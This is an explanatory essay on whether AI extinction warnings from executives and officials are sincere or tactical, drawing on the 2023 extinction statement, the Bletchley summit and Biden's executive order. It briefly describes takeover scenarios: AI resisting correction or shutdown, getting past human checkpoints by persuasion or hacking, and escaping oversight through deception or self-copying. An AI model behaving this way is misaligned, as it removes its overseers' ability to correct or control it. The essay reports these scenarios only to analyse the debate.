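# Are warnings of human extinction from AI a political tactic? The accusation against officials and companies, and the evidence

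## What the accusation says and what would prove it

Since 2023, the heads of AI companies, along with ministers, advisers and legislators, have publicly warned that artificial intelligence could kill all or nearly all humans. Critics say these extinction warnings are a tactic. They say the companies want rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, or publicity for a product that sounds powerful, and that the officials want a bigger budget, a new legal power or a promise from a foreign government. Most versions of the accusation involve a policy concession that the speaker wants from another party.

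*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of scenario behind the warnings. In the first, people use AI to make weapons such as new pathogens, or accidentally cause a disaster with it. In the second, which gets more attention in the literature, an AI system far more capable than humans pursues goals that conflict with theirs and resists being corrected or switched off.

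### The statement of May 2023

The best-known warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*.

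The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three frontier developers, which are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, also signed, as did Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, and mentions that leaders of Meta had not signed. Other signatories had no obvious AI business to protect, including Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers, and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

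The objection came the same day. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, wrote that the industry leaders on the list were the people best placed to use AI to gather power and wealth, and that the rules they had proposed "would further cement their power". Goudarzi (2023) reported a tweet by Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, saying that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias. In the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023), the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz wondered whether the campaign was linked to executives' calls for regulation. The newspaper added that Facebook had done something similar by asking for regulation and then taking part in the discussions when legislators wrote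 the laws.

Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT at Gresham College, also advised readers to watch for "anti-competitive special pleading" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. Despite this suspicion, he treated the danger as real in the same set of answers, because nobody can prove that machines cleverer than people would not find a way to eliminate them.

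Three years later, Kayser-Bril (2026) made a fuller version of the accusation in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He starts with the tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against cigarettes by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives do the reverse, playing up a future catastrophe so that present harms look small and only the makers of the technology seem able to control it. His main evidence is a sequence of events. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the words of the May statement and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months after that, he says, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. These events fit a plan, but they fit equally well with a politician finding the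 warning persuasive and then yielding to ordinary lobbying about something else. Kayser-Bril has no document that shows which explanation is right, and he thinks it more likely that the executives noticed the power of the story than that they agreed on it in a secret meeting.

### Emphasis, exaggeration, invention

Critics often run three charges together, and the evidence that would support one may do nothing for the others.

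The mildest version of the accusation is chosen emphasis, meaning that the speaker believes the warning and stresses it because it works on the audience. This is hardly in dispute for the 2023 statement. The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, expressed the hope of bringing extinction risk "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that mainstream politics will discuss. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that the organisers had not wanted to push a menu of thirty interventions. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) explains that the signatories did not agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it, and that a short sentence was something they could all sign. The organisers chose their words for effect, as campaigners generally do, but that is no reason to think anyone signed a sentence they didn't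 believe.

Exaggeration means stating a danger as greater, nearer or more certain than one believes it to be. To prove it, an accuser needs two conflicting statements that the same person made at about the same time, one to the audience and one to somebody the person had no reason to alarm. Showing that a warning was wrong is not enough, because the speaker may have believed it. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng describes how exaggeration might develop. He has seen people begin with mild statements, get attention and praise for them, and become more alarmist over time. But someone who has come to believe the stronger claims is no longer exaggerating, even if he changed his mind for a bad reason.

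The 2023 sentence is a poor target for this charge because it contains no probability, date or mechanism. Nello Cristianini, an AI professor at Bath, complained to the Science Media Centre that it gives no hint of which scenario could kill eight billion people, and added that Altman had been just as vague before the Senate. The complaint is fair, but this vagueness also means that someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sign the sentence honestly.

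The most serious accusation is that the speaker invented the warning and does not believe it. An opinion essay, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, argues that anyone who believed such warnings would stop work at once and lobby everyone else to stop. Otherwise, in its view, the companies "aren't really concerned about these risks" and talk this way to impress investors before a share offering, or to recruit engineers who like the subject.

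The dilemma leaves out at least two positions. Lazar and colleagues also argued that executives who expect existing systems or their immediate successors to kill everyone should shut down their data centres. But they concluded that most signatories think runaway AI is still some way off, and a person who thinks that can keep working today without contradiction. The second position concerns competition. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes a belief commonly ascribed to people who worry about extinction, that geopolitics and rivalry partly settle the future whatever a single developer does. Someone who holds it may keep building in the hope that a careful builder will get there before a careless one. This reasoning is convenient for the builder and may well be mistaken, but a person can follow it and still believe in the danger. Proving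 that the warnings are invented requires evidence that the people giving them don't believe them, such as private mockery of the danger.

If a memo turned up advising an executive to lead with extinction because the theme tests well with voters, it would prove that the emphasis was deliberate. It would barely change the case for the two more serious charges.

### How a warning could pay

The gain critics mention most is regulatory capture, which *Brainrot* (2026) defines as the process that directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of specific groups. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says AI is prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and those firms know more than the regulators, who then turn to them for expertise. An extinction warning makes that expertise seem more urgent. It can also justify requiring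 audits, licences and compliance staff, which a large company can afford but a small one may not. Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, says in TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* that people who sincerely expect catastrophe could be "unintentionally aiding big tech firms" in this way. Capture doesn't require anyone to lie or take a bribe, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says it "need not be a corrupt" process.

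A warning might instead benefit whoever issues it by drawing attention away from harms that AI does now. In 2023, Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute called talk of superintelligence "a distraction technique" and said it was dangerous while governments were still drafting their rules. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) credits Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff with the view that the story of an AI takeover hides a concentration of economic and computing power that is already under way. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) lists more overlooked problems, including strained power grids and water supplies and exploited workers. Researchers have run experiments to test whether people who hear about extinction lose interest in present harms.

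Critics also say the warnings work as advertising, since a product that might end the world must be a remarkable one. The columnist Brian Merchant wrote in March 2023 that apocalyptic talk was good marketing for a man in Altman's position. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes the case from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training and failures. The cards read like the legally required list of side effects in a drug commercial, but companies publish them voluntarily. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender repeated the point in a 2026 BBC article, calling the alarms part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power".

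None of this quite fits ministers, who don't sell AI models. For officials, the relevant idea is securitization, a term from international relations for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. Secrecy, emergency powers and spending outside the normal budget round are hard to justify as consumer protection but much easier to justify as preventing extinction. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) makes a related argument about "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared pictures of the future that shape what governments fund and regulate. Ng describes an electoral version, in which a legislator tells voters that all the others ignore the risk of extinction and promises to pass laws to protect them.

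Some of these gains conflict. Capture requires a government that legislates, whereas a company trying to distract regulators wants them to leave its present business alone. Warnings frightening enough to impress customers may also make them want a ban. Swoboda and colleagues argue that using talk of future catastrophe as a distraction would be risky for a company, because worried policymakers would probably regulate current AI more. An accuser therefore has to say which gain the speaker was after, because if every gain counts, the warning will look suspicious whatever happens next.

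### Bootleggers and Baptists

Sincere and self-interested people often ask for the same rule. The economist Bruce Yandle gave a well-known theory of why in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). His example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they have the trade to themselves while legal sellers are closed. Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, had noticed as a government economist that companies were sometimes afraid of losing the costly rules they lived under.

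Sixteen years later, Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that lasting regulation needs both groups, because moral argument and campaign money each fail alone. Baptists care about the principle of a rule, he added, while bootleggers care about its details and would support a Sunday ban on selling alcohol but not on drinking it. His best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which made every new coal-fired power plant install costly scrubbers whether or not it burned dirty coal. The rule pleased most environmental groups and the interests tied to high-sulfur coal in the eastern United States, but miners of cleaner western coal gained nothing from it. Yandle also included officials in his account, writing that the Secretary of Agriculture "donned Baptist clothing" when Congress threatened the subsidy for corn ethanol and he defended it as a way to lower greenhouse gas emissions.

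Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) finds a similar mixture of motives behind the public declarations about AI. Some people fear the far future, some are alarmed by present harms, and some want business revenue. If Yandle is right, the signatories of a list like that of May 2023 should have many different motives. We therefore can't judge Altman's sincerity by Robock's signature, or Robock's by Altman's stake in OpenAI. One person can also be both Baptist and bootlegger, which is probably the most common case among founders of AI companies and the hardest to judge.

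The theory is weak support for an accusation, as Yandle more or less admits when he says that once one knows what to look for, bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere". If someone profits from nearly every regulation that lasts, finding out who profits tells us little about how the warning arose.

### Five tests

The words alone, then, will not separate a believer from a cynic. Five questions can help, and one can put them to any speaker, in a company or a government:

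1. Do the speaker's private statements match the public ones?
2. Did the belief come before the interest?
3. Does the speaker bear a cost?
4. Does the demand follow from the danger?
5. Does any document show that someone chose the words for effect?

Private statements are the most important evidence, because people have the least to gain by pretending in them. An email or a diary can come close to proving that someone made up their warnings, or that they believed them. Such records are scarce, and most of those made public come from lawsuits and leaks, released by people who have taken a side in the dispute.

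If someone warned of extinction before there was a company or ministry that could benefit, they did not invent the warning to help it. David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped push for the 2023 statement, recalls that people used to mock him for worrying about extinction, according to PBS. But an early warning is weaker evidence against exaggeration, since people can keep repeating it after their confidence in it has faded.

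Krueger's story is also a small example of what economists call a costly signal, an act that supports a stated belief because someone who did not hold it would lose too much by doing it. Another example is Hinton, who left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to be free to speak about the dangers. Kayser-Bril applies the test to the executives, including Elon Musk, whose letter that March called for a moratorium on new language models, and finds that none of them observed it. This is limited evidence against them, because executives who expect their competitors to carry on have reason not to pause alone, even if they believe everything in the letter.

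Yandle's remark about details is the best guide for the fourth test. The details to check are whether the rule would reduce the danger if it passed, and whether it would bind the speaker as tightly as everyone else. If a company says the most capable models could kill everyone, builds such models, and asks for a licence that only newcomers must obtain, its demand does not follow from its warning. Lazar and colleagues say that the signatories' proposals had this defect, but they do not identify a proposal, so readers cannot check the claim.

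The record of the 2023 statement already includes documents showing that its emphasis was chosen. To prove more, a document would have to show that its writer believed something different from what they wanted said.

### What a motive is worth

How far should the discovery of a motive move anyone? Some made-up numbers help, provided nobody mistakes them for estimates.

Hearing a warning can lower a listener's suspicion that the speaker disbelieves it, even when the speaker stands to gain from it. Suppose the listener starts out 30% confident that such a speaker disbelieves the warning. Assume that, among speakers who stand to gain, 40% of disbelievers would give the warning and 60% of believers would, since believers are moved by fear as well as interest. Out of 100 such speakers, 12 of the 30 disbelievers and 42 of the 70 believers give the warning. Disbelievers make up 12 of the 54 who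 warn, so the listener's suspicion falls from 30% to 22%.

A critic may object that cynics are more eager to warn than that. If disbelievers warn 90% of the time and believers still warn 60% of the time, 27 of the 69 who warn are disbelievers, or 39%. That is more reason for suspicion, but not nearly enough to conclude that someone who warns is insincere.

Next, suppose an internal memo surfaces that a disbeliever would be twenty times as likely as a believer to write. The original odds of disbelief were 12 to 42. Multiplying them by twenty gives 240 to 42, or an 85% probability of disbelief, which is higher than pointing to the speaker's interests could have raised it.

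Most real evidence lies in between. If disbelievers are only twice as likely as believers to make a self-serving demand, the demand raises the probability of disbelief from 22% to 36%, and a second clue of equal strength would raise it to 53%. That second step assumes the clues are independent, and often they aren't. A self-serving demand and an unwillingness to pause may both come from the same commercial pressure, which believers also face. A motive alone proves little, because believers and disbelievers in the same job share it.

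### Whether the danger is real

Even if an investigator proved that every executive on the 2023 list had signed in bad faith, AI might still be able to kill everyone. That depends on what the systems can do and whether people can control them.

Swoboda and colleagues break three popular criticisms into premises. They call the one closest to the accusation the Distraction Argument. Its first premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate while urging self-regulation, leads companies to frame discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to aim their bills at future systems. The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion is that it does distract from them.

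The paper examines whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. Many signatories of the 2023 statement do not share the executives' interests. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible but concludes that the larger claim is unsupported. Its evidence that present harms have kept their share of attention is fairly thin and relies on a single blog post. One of its authors, Risto Uuk, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. His affiliation is a reason to check the argument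 carefully but not to reject it.

Even if both premises were true, the argument would show only that the warnings distract people, and a true warning can do that as well as a false one.

The other two criticisms do concern the danger or how to respond to it, and neither depends on who is sincere. One is that AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as carelessness and malice. We have reason to correct these anyway, so the critics conclude that AI takeover scenarios deserve few extra resources. Swoboda and colleagues reply that correcting the right failings may require studying those scenarios. They add that if every possible disaster counts as a human failing, the premise is trivially true and uninformative. The other criticism is that people could stop a superintelligence at several checkpoints, since they would have to build it, supply it, automate the economy around it, give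 it access to weapons and leave it running. The paper answers that a superintelligence could get past the later checkpoints by persuasion or hacking, but this relies heavily on how superintelligence is defined. Its answer on the first checkpoint is stronger. To prevent a superintelligence from being built, people would have to recognise the danger in time and then cooperate, and no leading developer joined the pause proposed in 2023.

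Critics can fairly reply that few people can assess such arguments and fewer still can inspect a frontier model. Most of the public therefore has to take the warning on trust, so the speaker's motive does matter. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* argues that alarm requiring special expertise favours industry insiders over democratic deliberation. In an example from Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 included a frightening story about the model but left out the prompts and interventions of the humans involved, and people who could not check the story repeated it.

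The reply justifies giving executives' warnings less weight. If an executive would issue the warning whether or not the danger were real, his warning is evidence of neither danger nor safety, and listeners should believe whatever they would have believed without it. The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Nick Clegg was sceptical of speculative predictions about AI when he was Meta's president of global affairs, and Meta had a great deal of money at stake. A listener who sets aside both warnings and reassurance from interested parties still has to consider Robock and Kane, and any evidence that outsiders can test.

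## The British government and the Bletchley Park summit

In March 2023 the British government mentioned existential risks only briefly in its white paper on AI regulation, and classed them as high in impact but low in probability. Seven months later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, read the Center for AI Safety's extinction warning aloud at the Royal Society, and the week after, he hosted the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. His critics attribute the change to the influence of AI companies or to his wish for a legacy.

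### What the government said

On 24 May 2023 Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. In their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they reported discussing risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The statement lists existential threats last and gives no estimate of their likelihood. Most of it is about cooperation, including voluntary safety measures that the labs might adopt and their promise to work with a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in public funding. It also describes Britain as "well placed to lead" the international discussion. Six days later all three executives signed the extinction statement, and Sunak responded that he was "looking very carefully" at the danger.

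In June Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce. In April he had warned in the Financial Times that a race to "God-like AI" could destroy humanity. Ministers had originally intended the taskforce to build up Britain's own AI capability. Under Hogarth it shifted its focus towards safety, and by September it had a new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce.

Sunak (2023) set out his position most fully on 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He began with weapons, terrorism and crime, then said humans could lose control of AI "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He quoted the extinction statement, but added that people did not need to be "losing sleep over" the risk right now and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be incredibly serious and many of the biggest developers were themselves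 warning about them. The Spectator's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) still called him "Dr Doom".

Sunak released the government's analysis the same day, and it was more cautious than he was. The main discussion paper reported that many experts feared a permanent and catastrophic loss of control, while many others thought it very unlikely. It called the risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed". The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, consulted more than fifty experts for an annex on later developments, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. In it, officials found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat. They wrote that to pose such a threat, AI systems would have to outpace the measures against them, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. A second annex, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025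 (Annex B)*, ranked fraud, cyber-attacks and child abuse images highest among the risks for the next two years.

A week later, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a common text at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". In its strongest phrase, the governments saw "potential" for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the most capable models. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns, and also mentioned bias and privacy. They took on no binding duties, but resolved to cooperate "as appropriate" and encouraged developers to be open about their plans. Because the text needed the consent of 28 governments, including China's, it was bound to be mild, so its wording is poor evidence of what Sunak believed.

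### The accusations

Two days before the summit, more than a hundred organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, criticised it in an open letter to Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reports that they called the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with the remote risks of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They argued that AI was already harming millions of people, such as workers fired by algorithm and borrowers profiled by postcode. Damini Satija of Amnesty International pointed out that Sunak had praised the use of AI against benefit fraudsters in his October speech and ignored research showing that such systems discriminate.

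The letter was right about the summit's scope. In its introduction to the event, the UK Government limited the discussion to misuse and loss of control. It also excluded low-risk narrow systems and any general model below the frontier, which probably ruled out most of the software the signatories had in mind. Present harms did receive some attention, at a roundtable on crime, elections and global inequality. The UK Government (2023) summary of that roundtable uses "existential" in a different sense, to describe a threat to democracy.

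It is harder to show that fear of extinction drew attention away from those harms. Sunak's ministers had chosen light regulation in the March white paper, when they thought extinction improbable and hardly worth discussing. Even without the summit, they would very likely have declined to pass a law on hiring or lending algorithms. The letter's better complaint, about who attended the summit, does not depend on whether fear of extinction had this effect.

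Evidence beyond the guest list also supports the accusation that companies set the agenda. Many of the people around the taskforce had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money and whose donors pay for much of the research on AI catastrophe. Three of the four organisations that became the taskforce's partners in September, including the Center for AI Safety, had money from these donors. David Krueger, who had helped push for the May statement, joined the taskforce as a researcher. Some of the movement's donors had also put money into OpenAI and Anthropic, and Hogarth himself had invested in Anthropic. That summer the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, presented Sunak's special advisers with a paper that explored licences for the most powerful models. Employees of DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had helped write it.

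Such access could well explain why Downing Street began to talk about extinction, but it explains less about what Downing Street did next, because Sunak did not adopt the licences. His officials were also wary of their informants. In Annex A they noted that many of the experts who expected human-level AI to arrive soon had a commercial interest in it. They added that companies needed to make their models look powerful to attract investors, and that such incentives were "highly likely to influence the public and private statements from industry figures". Critics of the summit could have made the same argument. The paper carried a note that it was not government policy, but Sunak chose to publish it on the day of his speech.

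Critics also suspected that Sunak, who faced an election by January 2025, wanted a personal legacy and a leading role for Britain in some field. He was fairly open about wanting the leading role. In the October speech he promised the world's first AI safety institute and the first global summit on AI safety, and predicted that leadership in safe AI would bring jobs and investment. He also told listeners three times that they could have peace of mind, a reassurance he could offer only if the public had something to worry about, and he repeated the phrase at the start of *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023).

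The government denied that a lobby had captured it. In September a spokesperson disputed the influence of effective altruism and said ministers had consulted widely on the white paper and received "a broad and diverse range of views". Sunak listed civil society among the summit's guests and said his new institute would study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. These statements answer the claim that the government had no interest in present harms, but not the signatories' objection that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited".

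### The five tests

None of these critics cites a private remark in which Sunak doubted or mocked the danger. The joint statement of 24 May lists the subjects of the meeting but not who raised them. Registers of ministers' meetings would add little, since they typically give only a name, a date and a few words on the purpose.

Matt Clifford, who prepared the summit as Sunak's representative, came closest to an unguarded statement at a conference of effective altruists in London in June 2023. He encouraged the attendees to join the government and cautioned them that hyping apocalyptic risks was not usually an effective way to deal with policymakers. He would have been unlikely to say this if he had chosen warnings of extinction as a political tactic. But his advice was about persuading officials, and a politician may think differently about voters.

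Sunak showed no public sign of worrying about extinction before the spring of 2023, and when he began to worry, his concern came with an international role for Britain. This is consistent with a political tactic, but his behaviour would have looked much the same if he had simply been persuaded. ChatGPT was a few months old, and hundreds of scientists had just signed a warning. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, said that institutes like his had been petitioning the government for years and that he was not sure they had got any better at it. The evidence of earlier belief is stronger for Hogarth, who published his warning before he held a public post, though he had a financial interest as an investor in Anthropic.

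Sunak said the £100 million for the taskforce was more than any other country had spent on AI safety. In the same speech he mentioned almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and £2.5 billion for quantum computers. A prime minister who merely liked the idea of a safety summit could easily have afforded the taskforce, so the spending is weak evidence of what he believed.

Sunak asked for too little, given the danger he described. He argued that only the companies were testing their models, that they should not be "marking their own homework", and that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not understand. Those arguments support building a team of testers inside government. But that is a small step if one seriously expects that machines might escape human control, because testers without legal powers can examine only what a company agrees to show them. The modesty of his request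 weakens the accusation that he used fear to gain authority. It fits a different accusation better, that the companies got a respectful hearing and no rules. It does not show that he disbelieved his own warning, since governments often do too little about dangers they acknowledge.

The documents on wording are also evidence against the more serious charges. In October, Sunak described the risk of extinction much as the officials' papers did, as very unlikely, disputed, and serious enough to study. But the emphasis was his choice, since he could have given a speech on AI safety without using the word "extinction". The word also helped to justify a summit he wanted to host.

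### What Britain gained

The most durable gain was the AI Safety Institute, which Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes as the first state-backed body for evaluating the safety of advanced models. Other governments copied it. Looking back on its first year, the institute counted ten such bodies in an international network and reported joint tests with its American counterpart. Britain also started a series of summits, with the next one in Seoul in 2024. This was a good return on a modest budget for a middle-sized country with no British-owned frontier developer.

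The government's access to models was less certain. On the second day at Bletchley, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, joined the leaders of ten countries and the European Union in a statement on testing (UK Government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). Perrigo's *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) reported that the labs would give governments early access to their systems but that "details were light". The following spring, four people close to the matter said that neither OpenAI nor Meta had let the institute test its next models before release. Nick Clegg, speaking for Meta, complained that companies could not be "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction.

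Sunak had a majority in the House of Commons and could have asked it to require companies to hand over their models. Instead, he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and called this a point of principle. This falls well short of securitization, because Sunak described the threat but played down its likelihood and asked for hardly any exceptional measures.

### After Sunak

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Labour sought more legal power than Sunak had sought, while talking much less about extinction, but no bill to create the rules followed.

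In February 2025 the new government declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris, which about sixty other countries had accepted. It objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Days later ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Opinio Juris wrote that British policy "took a sharp turn". The change was a setback for the signatories of the 2023 letter, since Sunak had at least promised that the institute would look at bias. But ministers now cited security against criminals and hostile states, a reason that had little to do with extinction.

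The institute prospered. When Anthropic decided in 2026 that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release, the British institute was the only body outside the United States to get access for a safety assessment, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. That access depended on Anthropic's consent. Within a week the institute had published an evaluation warning that Mythos could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. Labour kept the institute even though it had no share in Sunak's legacy, which suggests that the institute's work had value beyond the publicity it brought him.

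The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

Neither Sunak nor his successors put a frontier AI bill before Parliament in the three years after Bletchley. A government using fear to obtain powers would presumably have asked for them while the fear was fresh. The record fits a government that wanted prestige, expertise and investment, and chose to emphasise a warning it probably believed, in a weak form, because doing so helped it to get them. By September 2026 the pressure for binding law was coming from a committee that cited severe risks to human rights, which was much closer to the concerns of the 2023 letter than to the warning Sunak had read out at the Royal Society.

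## The Biden administration, its executive order and its advisers

Sunak read an extinction warning aloud but asked Parliament for no new powers. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that used a defence statute to make AI companies report to the government. The order never mentions extinction. Biden's critics still say his officials used fear of catastrophe to bring AI under central control and leave it to a few obedient companies.

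Vice President Kamala Harris came closest to an extinction warning. In a speech in London on 1 November, she said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger the very existence of humanity. She then asked if it was not existential for an elderly man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. A speaker trying to distract people from present harms would be unlikely to raise one in the same speech.

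In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, quoted Vice President Kamala Harris's remarks at Bletchley, where she answered a question about "existential threats" by talking about disinformation. He concluded that the administration wanted to censor speech.

### Andreessen's account

The most serious version of the accusation comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups. He and his partner Ben Horowitz went to Washington in May 2024. They said on their podcast, quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, that they had met Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser.

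Andreessen has described the trip several times. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that November that the officials planned "full government control" and had advised him "don't even start startups", according to Grabien's transcript, *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, reprints a version in which AI was to be "a game of two or three big companies" wrapped in a "government cocoon", with officials protecting them from competition and dictating what they did. Mind Matters carries the longest version, in which "very senior people in the White House" told him that the days of writing code and releasing it on the internet were over.

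Andreessen attributes these lines to the officials as a group, so it is unclear who is supposed to have said them. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that he also described a young, "radicalized" staff in an interview with the journalist Bari Weiss. Zients and Sullivan hardly fit that description, though he may also have met junior staff. Weiss's outlet, The Free Press, disclosed that he and his wife had been small early investors in it.

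The story was milder in July 2024, when the two partners explained on their podcast why they supported Donald Trump. They complained that people in the White House were sure start-ups would not matter and that only a few companies would be able to field big models. Many people in the industry made the same forecast, because training a leading model had become so expensive. In the November version of the story, the forecast had become a plan to keep start-ups out. Perhaps the partners held something back in July. Or they may have heard an economic prediction from people they distrusted and later remembered it as a threat.

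TechCrunch noted in December 2024 that it was not known whom Andreessen had met or how the others remembered the conversation. The podcast gives two names, but the account of what was said relies on his and Horowitz's memories. Visitor logs could confirm who attended, but only notes or a recording could confirm what anyone said.

Altman said he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies and had never heard anyone propose such a plan, TechCrunch reported. But he was not describing Andreessen's meetings, and he had reason to deny being a favourite, since his company would have been an obvious candidate for government protection. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called the account "True" in March 2026 and said the staffers involved had gone to Anthropic, but he did not work in Biden's White House. Pirate Wires, which is critical of Biden's AI policy, says most of Biden's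 top AI advisers went to universities and think tanks.

Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, has answered a related accusation. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used freedom-of-information documents to trace how he was hired. Jason Matheny, then a senior White House official, recruited him from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded. CSET's main funder was the foundation of an early investor in Anthropic. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed it each month. Buchanan replied that he had followed the law and the ethics code, and that he "answered only to President Biden" and senior aides. His reply does not settle what Andreessen heard from Zients, Sullivan or anyone else.

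If Andreessen remembers every word correctly, officials wanted a few companies under tight control, and wanted it more than they admitted in public, which would be a serious matter. But an official who sincerely feared that a widely available model could help someone build a pathogen would want the same thing, since a few laboratories are easier to watch than thousands. Nobody in the lines he quotes mentions extinction or admits to doubting the danger. His account is therefore much better evidence of what the officials wanted than of whether they believed their own warnings.

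### What the order required

Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register and consists mostly of instructions to government departments. Biden relied on two laws to apply the order to private companies. The first was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president direct industry for national defence. The second was an emergency-powers law, which he invoked under a national emergency over foreign hacking that dated from 2015. He used it to order rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models.

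Under the Defense Production Act, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". He defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. He gave three examples:

- making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
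- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically for powerful cyberattacks
- escaping human control or oversight through deception

Until the department could write better technical criteria, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. At its full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach the 10^26 threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of the time, well below that threshold.

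Developers above the threshold had to disclose what they were training or planned to train, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of safety tests, including any on biological weapons and on whether a model could copy itself. They did not need a licence or other permission to train or release a model, and the order did not limit computation or ban publishing models.

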